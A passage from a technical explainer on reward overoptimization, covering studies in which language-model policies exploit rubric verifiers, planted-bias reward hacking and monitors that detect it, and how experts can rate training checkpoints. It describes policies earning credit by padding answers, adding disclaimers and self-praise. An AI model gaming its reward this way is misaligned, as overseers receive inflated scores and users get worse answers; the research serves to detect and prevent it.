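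The judge, GPT-4.1, scored a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" with equal weight. The equal weighting matters because physicians marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time. A judge that always answered "met" would be right that often, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in the decisions, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 per cent. The rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

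The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 as a judge marked fewer criteria as met than a physician-aligned judge did for all 11 models compared. A strict judge like this withholds points from good answers. A lenient judge is more dangerous in training, because the policy can learn to produce the outputs that wrongly earn credit.

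### Exploiting the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested this by training the same policy with a weak verifier and a strong one. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, which they trained with the GRPO algorithm on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a dataset of criteria written by language models rather than experts.

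GPT-4o-mini was the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but were not used in training. The reference score gave credit for a criterion only if all three models did.

To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let $N_k = 1$ if the training verifier credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k = 1$ if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

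$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

summed over all prompts and criteria. If the verifier newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50 per cent.

| | Weak verifier, medicine | Strong verifier, medicine | Weak verifier, science | Strong verifier, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training (%) | 82.9 | 92.1 | 75.8 | 92.1 |
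| Decisions that wrongly gave credit before training (%) | 10.3 | 4.8 | 19.8 | 5.5 |
| Exploitation rate during training (%) | 39 rising to 65 | 15–21, no upward trend | 63 rising to 75 | 19–28, no upward trend |

In medicine, the weak verifier wrongly gave credit in about a tenth of its decisions on the untrained policy's answers. By the end of training, the panel rejected about two thirds of the verifier's new credits. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise.

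In medicine, the reference score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's score kept rising. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

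The exploitation rate may have risen partly because real improvements were running out, which would make wrong credits a larger share of new credits. But the researchers also found more wrong credits as training went on. Models classified 53,447 of them into three types of failure. The floor plan examples in this table are invented.

| Verifier failure | Share of wrong credits (%) | Floor plan example |
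|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | The criterion asks for a sunny kitchen beside the dining area, and the verifier accepts a dark one in the right place |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6 | The criterion asks for a labelled escape route, and the verifier assumes that an unlabelled staircase is one |
| Matching the topic but not the exact requirement | 29.4 | The criterion asks for a bathroom that opens off the hall, and the verifier accepts any bathroom |

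The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

The panel may not be a better judge than the strong training verifier it is used to check. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all these models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions in each field. The panel members had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 per cent. The strong verifier did about as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak one had 76.3 and 74.5. The panel rejects a fifth of the strong verifier's new credits, but some of those rejections may be disagreements between equally good judges. The researchers call their exploitation rates a lower bound because a rejection must be unanimous, but that holds only if the three members don't share mistakes. The experts had also judged answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy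 trained to earn credit.

### A stopping signal from the policy

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. Their self-internalization gap compares how the policy behaves with and without the rubric $C$ in its prompt:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x,C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi(y|x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

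They show the policy the rubric, draw ten answers to each prompt, and calculate how likely the same policy would be to write each answer without the rubric. The gap is the answer's log-probability without the rubric minus its log-probability with it, divided by the answer's length $|y|$ to give an average per token. A gap of −0.3 means that a typical token is about 26 per cent less likely without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it.

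In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reference score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training verifier's score was highest at or near the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop early. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, however, choosing checkpoints by the gap had only a small practical benefit. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score gave a reference score 0.45 to 1.81 percentage points below the best checkpoint's, depending on the size of the policy, while choosing by the gap gave one at most 0.13 points below.

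The method needs a policy that can follow a written rubric. Qwen could do this even before training, scoring 0.75 on the medical rubrics when it could see them and 0.25 when it couldn't. The version of FloorPlan-LLaMa that generates plans from room categories can't read a list of criteria. The gap between the two scores also measures progress only towards meeting the rubric's criteria. With the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's answers.

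### When the criteria are incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of judges to compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with the untrained policy's answers on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 per cent when they did not. Their preference for the untrained policy without the rubric is the study's evidence for the second source of failure, missing criteria.

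The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose criteria they had not used in training.

| Dimension | Untrained, medical prompts | Trained, medical prompts | Untrained, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
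| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points and every other rating fell. On HealthBench the overall decline was much smaller.

The judges had no rubric, but their prompt may have influenced the result. They were told to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The prompt also listed conciseness as one of the dimensions. A doctor who values thoroughness might have rated the trained policy higher.

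Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in medicine. In *Eat Your Precision*, they trained the same base model on the same medical rubrics with a different verifier. GPT-5.4, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, chose the trained policy over the untrained one only 10.6 per cent of the time.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the training with three random seeds, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues had used one seed per setting. Two judges from different model families, neither of which was given a rubric, preferred the untrained medical policy in 65.7 and 93.6 per cent of pairs. In science, one judge preferred the untrained policy in 90.3 per cent of pairs, but the other did so in only 1.2 per cent. Both judges preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing. The reversal seems fairly robust in medicine, but the result in science depends on which model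 is the judge.

### Why the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics reward an answer much more for what it contains than for what it avoids. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria. Presence-based criteria, such as listing three symptoms or advising a visit to a doctor, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while absence-based criteria, such as making no false statements, carried 8.6 per cent. The set that physicians wrote for HealthBench was somewhat more balanced, at 76.1 and 22.5 per cent.

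It is easy to list the facts an answer should include but hard to list every way it could mislead. A rubric for floor plans could have the same problem. An architect can quickly write down the rooms and connections a home needs, but may not think to prohibit a column in the middle of the living room until a generated plan includes one.

During training, the policy's success on presence-based criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its success on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The first change added about 13.4 points to a reward out of 100, and the second subtracted less than 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every absence-based criterion, its reward would have risen by about 9 points. Success on safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, perhaps because the policy could add them to almost any answer.

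The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Across checkpoints for the same prompt, success on presence-based criteria correlated with length (0.53) and with the number of false claims (0.20), but almost not at all with the proportion of claims that were false. Longer answers therefore contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary the balance of the criteria. Length, claims and rubric scores all changed during the same training, so any of them could have changed for another reason. A causal test would train otherwise identical policies on rubrics that give different shares of their weight to absence-based criteria.

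In a related change, Ryu and colleagues combined the rubric score with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The policy covered about as much of the rubric as before, but its win rate against the untrained policy rose from 10.6 to 68.0 per cent. This is better evidence that the original reward lacked something important. But the new reward directly favoured correctness and penalised unnecessary content, and the judge's instructions emphasised both, so some improvement on that test was likely.

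*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to adding up the criteria scores than to the criteria themselves. When scores are summed, a policy can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easier advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another model, as the judge. Its score on the criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

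The researchers edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 clinical cases to see what the reward encouraged. Adding a mention of a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so a policy could gain reward by making both changes.

They then grouped the criteria without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening answers by 42 per cent recovered almost none of it, so length alone is a poor explanation for the loss.

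The way criteria are combined clearly matters, but it accounts for only a third of the loss, so missing criteria and other causes could account for the rest. Grouping also creates compound criteria, and the most common verifier error in Mahmoud and colleagues' data was passing a response that met only part of a compound criterion. Other researchers change the checklist during training, by rewriting its criteria or, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), by hiding some of them at random.

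Only models judged these trained policies. Their judgements show that strong model judges disagree with a rubric score, but physicians might disagree with both.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a verifier has or when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a bias of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

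$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is a model judge's ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the output. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, a large bonus on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature was a particular word or phrase (lexical bias), a blessing or friendly closing (tone), praise for the answer itself (self-praise) or a fixed layout (format).

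The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They defined the start of exploitation as the first step where the biased reward had clearly separated from the clean one and the feature had become common in high-scoring outputs. Because this step depends on how "clearly" and "common" are defined, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

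Exploitation began in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were friendly tone on VerInstruct and fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy produced such outputs too rarely to learn from the bonus in the time available.

To explain the timing, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before exploitation began in any run. They divided the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

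| Task | Planted bias | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Exploitation generally began earlier when the ratio was higher. The researchers suggest that rewarding good answers also reinforces the features those answers happen to have, so the policy soon produces the favoured feature often enough for the bonus to reinforce it. If so, a verifier's most dangerous biases may be those toward features that often accompany real quality, such as neat furniture in a good floor plan. However, there were only six runs, and the two in which exploitation began latest both involved self-praise, which may be slow to appear for some other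 reason.

The exploitation then spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. In most runs, the share of outputs with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps, but the fixed format on VerInstruct spread much more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the fixed format 66 per cent of the time and the others at least 95 per cent of the time.

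Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the lexical and tone biases, the score still rose, to 44.4 and 43.2, but with self-praise it fell to 36.1. A before-and-after check like the one on FloorPlan-LLaMa would have missed the exploitation of the lexical and tone biases.

The clean score also comes from a model acting as a judge. Two of the researchers checked outputs from 24 training steps against the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is evidence that the judge applies the rubrics well, but it provides little evidence about aspects of medical quality that the rubrics omit.

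Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether a model could find the start of exploitation from the training records, without access to the clean score or information about which bias they had planted. A monitor that examined one checkpoint at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. An agent that could compare early and late outputs, form a hypothesis and then search the steps in between detected it in all six. The agent's best version was within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs. In the sixth, the fixed format on VerInstruct, it was 82 steps late, but the change there was so gradual that the 12 pairs of thresholds gave dates ranging from step 301 to step 443.

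## Testing whether expert quality still rises

The researchers who planted a bias in their verifier could tell when exploitation began because they knew what to look for. A team training a floor plan generator on architects' ratings has no known bias to look for, so it needs architects to judge the plans. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system with held-out human judgements. But the final generator can beat the untrained one even after quality has started to fall, so the architects also need to rate plans from intermediate stages of training.

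### Before training

The team should first write down what would count as a decline. For example, a decline might mean that architects' mean overall rating ends training at least 0.3 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than it was earlier. Anyone who chooses the criterion after seeing the results can usually find some dimension that fell and another that rose.

The test panel should consist of architects who did not rate the reward model's training plans. In OpenAI's summarisation experiment, the same pool of labellers judged both the training summaries and the test summaries, so the results don't show whether other people would have agreed with them. A few of the original raters should still score a sample of the new plans. If their scores match the reward model's but the new architects' scores do not, the reward model has correctly learned the original panel's standards, and the new panel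 has different ones.

The team also keeps a few hundred briefs out of training. At every stage, the generator draws plans for these same briefs with the same settings. The architects rate the first plan for each brief, even if it is unusable, because choosing the best-looking one would add another round of selection.

### A trial with best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ sampling can reveal a bad reward model before the team runs reinforcement learning. Suppose the untrained generator draws 256 plans for each of 200 briefs and the reward model scores them all. For each brief, the team takes the highest-scoring plan among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, which corresponds to at most 0, 0.64, 1.84, 3.17 and 4.55 nats of KL divergence. The generator draws 51,200 plans, but the architects rate no more than 1,000. If their overall ratings fall as $n$ grows, the reward model needs to be fixed.

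Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, provide evidence that such a trial says something about reinforcement learning. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the reference score, giving a curve $f(x)$, and to the proxy reward, giving $g(x)$, where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Their measure is the area between the curves as a share of the area under the reference curve, up to the strongest selection tested, $m$:

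$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^m |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^m f(x)\,dx}$$

Kim and colleagues measured $\gamma$ for 14 reward models on 500 maths problems, with up to 1,024 draws per problem and answer correctness as the reference. The value of $\gamma$ explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in PPO training results. Maths answers can be checked without human raters, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works with expert opinion.

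$\gamma$ can be large while quality is still rising. If $f(x) = x(1-0.2x)$, $g(x) = x$ and $m = 2.44$, $\gamma$ is 0.48, but the reference score keeps rising until $x = 2.5$. For floor plans, the architects' ratings at each $n$ are therefore more informative than one summary figure.

Good results in the trial don't guarantee success either, because reinforcement learning can move the generator much further.

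### Rating the checkpoints

During training, the team saves many copies of the generator, called checkpoints, and measures the KL divergence of each from the starting version. It then picks a few for rating at roughly equal steps in the square root of the KL divergence, since the measured curves are simplest on that scale. For a run that ends at 40 nats, the team would pick the starting version and the checkpoints nearest 1, 4, 10, 18, 28 and 40 nats. When the reward is a rubric, the team can also use the exploitation rate or the self-internalization gap to decide where to add another checkpoint.

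The architects see all the plans in the same drawing style and in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. If they rated the checkpoints in training order and grew stricter over the afternoon, the later checkpoints would seem worse than they are. The team also includes some existing plans by human designers and repeats a few plans to check whether the architects' standards have changed.

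Each architect gives an overall rating, writes a sentence explaining it and then rates function and circulation. This order keeps the list of dimensions from influencing the overall rating, but it doesn't remove the halo effect. An architect who dislikes a plan's dark bedrooms may also mark down its circulation. The reward model's circulation score would then look wrong, when the actual problem is that daylight isn't one of the rated dimensions. A second group of architects should therefore rate only the dimensions. Architects should also examine some plans for much longer, because in a short review they can miss faults that training has made harder to see.

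Researchers should repeat the whole training run with several random seeds, the starting numbers that make otherwise identical runs differ. More ratings of one run cannot show whether another run would behave similarly. Suppose quality falls by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points in three runs. A $t$-test gives a $t$-value of 5.2, above the 5 per cent threshold of 4.3. Falls of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 have the same average but a $t$-value of 2.6, so three seeds are enough only if their results are similar.

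### Reading the curves

The team plots the proxy reward, each dimension score and the architects' overall rating against KL divergence. This table gives invented results for a reward model fitted to ratings from 1 to 10.

| KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Circulation, reward model | Circulation, architects | Function, architects | Overall, architects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
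| 1 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| 18 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| 28 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.8 |

Up to 4 nats, every score rises, as the team wanted. If the run had stopped there, the results would not show what happens with further training.

Between 4 and 18 nats, the architects' ratings of function and circulation both rise, but their overall rating falls by half a point. The most likely explanation is that the plans are losing a quality nobody rated. The architects' written reasons may show what it is, and a fresh panel can then rate that quality at the same checkpoints.

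Averages like these could also arise without a missing criterion. Suppose a tenth of the plans at 18 nats have an unusable corridor and a circulation rating of 1, while the others' circulation ratings rise to 6.4. Mean circulation still rises, to 5.9. If the architects rate the plans with unusable corridors 1 overall and still rate the others 6.1, the overall mean falls to 5.6. The team should therefore look at the spread of ratings as well as the mean.

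From 18 to 40 nats, the reward model's circulation score rises by 0.7 while the architects' score falls by 0.6. The reward model is therefore scoring a stated criterion wrongly, unless the original raters still agree with its scores. The ratings can also show whether the reward model still ranks the better plans for a given brief higher, even though its average score no longer follows the architects'. New ratings of these plans could help correct the reward model.

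These curves would not show a loss of variety. A generator that answers a brief with the same good plan 20 times will get a high mean rating, but it's of little use to a client who wants alternatives. At each checkpoint, the team can generate 20 plans per brief and count how many have different room connections, and architects can judge whether sets of plans offer real choices. Lower is better for the Diversity score in *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, as it is for FID, so the score should not be read as a count of different designs.

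### How many ratings are enough

The thirteen judges who scored the trained FloorPlan-LLaMa's plans for Yin and colleagues gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.90. Suppose the new panel's ratings vary as much, so $\sigma = 1.9$, and the team wants to detect a fall of $\delta = 0.3$ points. It uses a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. Each checkpoint then needs

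$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 3.61}{0.09} \approx 630$$

independent ratings. With 100 ratings per checkpoint, the power would be only 20 per cent. The median evaluation of generated text uses about 100 items, according to a review cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), and only 23 per cent of papers report a statistical analysis of their results. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found similarly low power in real ratings of summaries. For systems that differed by one to two points on an automatic measure, 100 texts gave a power of about 0.20 and 500 texts about 0.50.

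If the architects choose between plans from two checkpoints instead, detecting a 55 per cent preference against an even split takes

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}\big)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 780$$

independent comparisons.

**Several ratings per plan.** These figures assume each rating is of a different plan. If $k$ architects rate each plan and a single architect's reliability is $r_1$, the total number of ratings needed rises by a factor of $1+(k-1)r_1$. With $r_1 = 0.40$ and five architects per plan, the factor is 2.6, so each checkpoint needs about 1,640 ratings of 328 plans. Since the generator can easily draw new plans, it is better to have most plans rated once and a minority rated twice to measure reliability.

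By the same formula, if all thirteen of Yin and colleagues' judges scored all 150 sets of images, their 1,950 ratings per generator were equivalent to about 336 independent ratings. Without pairing, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.41 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that 34 per cent of the text evaluations it examined did not report the number of ratings per item, so this calculation cannot be done for them.

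It is best to have the same architects rate every checkpoint, because some are stricter than others. Suppose architects' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. If eight architects rate one checkpoint and eight others rate the next, differences in strictness alone add a standard error of 0.4 to the difference between the checkpoints' average ratings, however many plans the architects rate. The differences in strictness cancel out if every architect rates equal numbers of plans from each checkpoint.

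Architects may also disagree about whether the plans have got worse. If the change they see has a standard deviation of 0.4 across architects, a study needs at least 14 of them to draw a conclusion about architects in general, however many plans each one rates. A smaller panel can support conclusions only about its own members.

**Using the same briefs for every checkpoint can reduce the number needed.** A difficult site lowers the ratings of plans from every checkpoint. If the same architect rates two checkpoints' plans for the same brief, the team can analyse the difference between the ratings, which removes the effects of the site and the architect's strictness. If the two ratings have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of briefs needed per checkpoint falls from 630 to $630(1-\rho)$, or 315 at $\rho = 0.5$.

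Seven checkpoints would then take 2,205 ratings, or about 110 hours at three minutes per plan. Generalising to other architects would take more ratings. With the disagreement described above, 28 architects and 630 briefs would be enough. Dividing the briefs among three seeds would not increase the number of ratings, but each run on its own could then reveal only larger falls.

Pairing helps comparisons too. At $\rho = 0.5$, a fall of 0.3 points corresponds to a preference of about 56 per cent, which takes about 495 comparisons to detect. If the architects use the scale consistently, ratings need only 315 pairs because they also record the size of each difference. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence but not for repetition, where most summaries received the top score. Comparisons may therefore suit overall quality and circulation, while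 a yes/no question is enough for a rare fault such as a blocked door.

The team should also be careful when it picks the peak from the curve, because random error would put the highest mean about 0.2 points above the lowest even if true quality were the same at all seven checkpoints. One solution is to find the peak using half the briefs and test the later fall on the other half, though the test then needs more briefs in total. If the test finds no significant fall, the team should report the confidence interval. With 630 independent ratings per checkpoint, the interval extends 0.21 points either way, so an observed change of zero doesn't rule out a fall of 0.2.

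### What reward model benchmarks predict

These tests would be unnecessary if a benchmark could show in advance which reward models would keep tracking expert judgement during training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a benchmark can do this. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must score the one correct reply above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on tasks such as maths and programming when the reward model chose the best of 16 replies.

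The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with PPO against 17 reward models. The language model's average score on nine automatic tests was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Score with best of 16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy and its prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
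| Deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a different model or trained on other prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark identified the deliberately poor reward models. Among the matched ones, however, a gap of almost 19 points in benchmark score led to no clear difference after PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. Without the three deliberately poor models, the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results is −0.72, but that partly reflects the researchers' choice of mismatched models.

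Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their results do not show whether performance fell afterwards. The results are still a reason to build the reward model from the same base as the generator, as Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues did for FLOORA. FloorPlan-LLaMa's reward model is built on CLIP, a different network from its generator. Nobody has tested whether this mismatch matters as much for floor plans.

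*R-Align* (2026) trained policies against two reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but while one policy kept improving on general, scientific, programming and instruction-following tests, the other's average score collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score. Training against its smaller reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer.

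A better choice of test examples can make a benchmark more predictive. Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for a maths benchmark by how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each explained. The RewardBench design, which pairs a human-written solution with a wrong answer from one model, explained only 3 per cent. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and step-by-step machine versions averaged 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by style. Comparing three correct and three wrong answers from various models explained up to 94 per cent.

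For floor plans, this suggests testing the reward model on good and bad plans from several generators, all drawn in the same style. A test that pairs architects' plans with generated ones might only measure whether the reward model can tell their drawing styles apart. But different benchmarks best predicted $\gamma$ and the results of PPO, so even a carefully built test can't replace expert ratings of the trained generator's plans.

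### Forecasting the first part of the curve

Architects' ratings of existing plans can also forecast how quality will respond to light optimisation pressure. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start from the exponential formula for the ideal policy. If $D$ is the KL divergence, $q$ a plan's expert rating and $r$ its proxy reward, the gain in mean quality is approximately

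$$A\sqrt{D} + BD, \qquad A = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)}{\sigma_r}, \qquad B = \frac{\kappa_{qrr}}{\sigma_r^2} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)\,\kappa_{rrr}}{3\sigma_r^4}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, $\kappa_{qrr} = \mathbb{E}[(q-\bar q)(r-\bar r)^2]$ and $\kappa_{rrr} = \mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)^3]$. The first term gives the initial gain. A negative $B$ means that the gain is already starting to level off.

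The forecast was accurate up to 0.10 nats, the highest level Choi and colleagues tested. On a set of summaries with repeated human ratings, the average gain at 0.10 nats was 0.215 points and the average forecast error was 0.017. With GPT-4o's scores as the proxy, the gain was 0.068 and the error was 0.012. These gains come from giving more weight to existing summaries with high proxy scores, not from training a model. In a separate test with DPO, where another reward model supplied the reference score, the real gain was about half of what ideal optimisation would have achieved.

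The range is very small, since even choosing the better of two outputs corresponds to about 0.19 nats. Outside it, the error can be large. In the three-plan example, $A$ is 2.41 and $B$ is −0.58 for the untrained policy. The formula predicts a mean expert quality of 6.62 at 0.10 nats, close to the true value of 6.59. But it predicts 7.58 at 0.75 nats, where the true value is 6.51, and 8.25 at 2.29 nats, where the true value is 3.86. The forecast can therefore be used to reject a reward model that fails from the start, but not to locate a later peak.

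Choi and colleagues point out that rating 300 items a second time takes only 300 extra judgements, and the team can reuse the ratings to compare several reward models.

### Using a model judge between expert checks

A model judge can rate every checkpoint overnight, while a panel of architects may be available only a few times. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for metrics that reveal when a reward model's judgements disagree with held-out evaluations. A judge used to check the reward model must not also supply the training reward, and it should preferably come from a different model family so it is less likely to share the reward model's mistakes.

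High average agreement with architects is not enough. FLOORA's model judge matched architects on 77.5 per cent of pairs. Suppose a judge agrees with architects 85 per cent of the time when they prefer the later checkpoint's plan, but only 70 per cent of the time when they prefer the earlier one's. If the architects prefer the earlier plan in 55 per cent of pairs, the judge will choose the later plan in

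$$0.45 \times 0.85 + 0.55 \times 0.30 = 0.5475$$

or about 55 per cent. Its agreement with the architects is still 77 per cent, yet it reports an improvement where they see a decline. The team must therefore measure agreement separately for each direction, on pairs from the checkpoints it wants to compare.

Even if the judge is equally accurate in both directions, its errors make small changes harder to detect. At 77.5 per cent accuracy, a true preference of 55 per cent appears as 52.75 per cent, and detecting it takes about 2,600 comparisons instead of 780.

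At a checkpoint where architects rate a random sample of the plans, the team can correct the judge's mean score for all the plans by adding the average difference between the two sets of ratings on that sample (architects' rating minus judge's). If the judge gives 1,000 plans a mean of 7.2 but rates the sample 0.6 points higher than the architects do, the corrected mean is 6.6. If the judge's scores are suitably rescaled and have a correlation of $\rho$ with the architects' ratings, and the judge rates far more plans than the architects, this correction also reduces the number of expert ratings needed to about $630(1-\rho^2)$. That is about 400 at $\rho = 0.6$ and 230 at $\rho = 0.8$, but still about 570 at $\rho = 0.3$.

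The team has to assume that the correction changes little between expert checks. If the judge scores 0.6 points too high at 4 nats and 0.7 too high at 18, its corrected scores are a reasonable guide to the checkpoints in between. If it instead scores 1.1 points too high at 18 nats, its error has grown by more than the 0.3-point fall the team wants to detect, and architects need to rate the intermediate checkpoints too. After the latest expert check, the team can use the judge's scores to choose which checkpoint the architects should see next, but not to establish that quality is still rising.

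Choi and colleagues advise recalibrating whenever the judge, its prompt, the scoring rule or the human standard changes. If only the prompts or outputs change, they suggest starting with a small set of new repeated ratings. Training changes the outputs continually, so the architects should also return to rate new plans when the generator's KL divergence rises well above the last value they checked, or when its plans become noticeably less varied.

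## Limiting the divergence

If the architects' overall ratings peak at the checkpoint nearest 4 nats and then fall, the team can use that checkpoint and discard the later ones. This requires nothing beyond the ratings, but the generator stays only as good as it was when the reward stopped being a good guide. Improving it further requires a reward that stays accurate for longer, and the methods for getting one require anything from extra computing to many hours of experts' time.

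### Stopping early and penalising distance

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty has much the same effect as early stopping. The penalty can also lower the policy's final quality when the reward model is poor. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained policies with PPO against single reward models fitted to preferences with a quarter of the labels wrong. A penalty weight of 0.2 prevented a decline in the reference score, which came from a larger reward model, but considerably lowered its final value.

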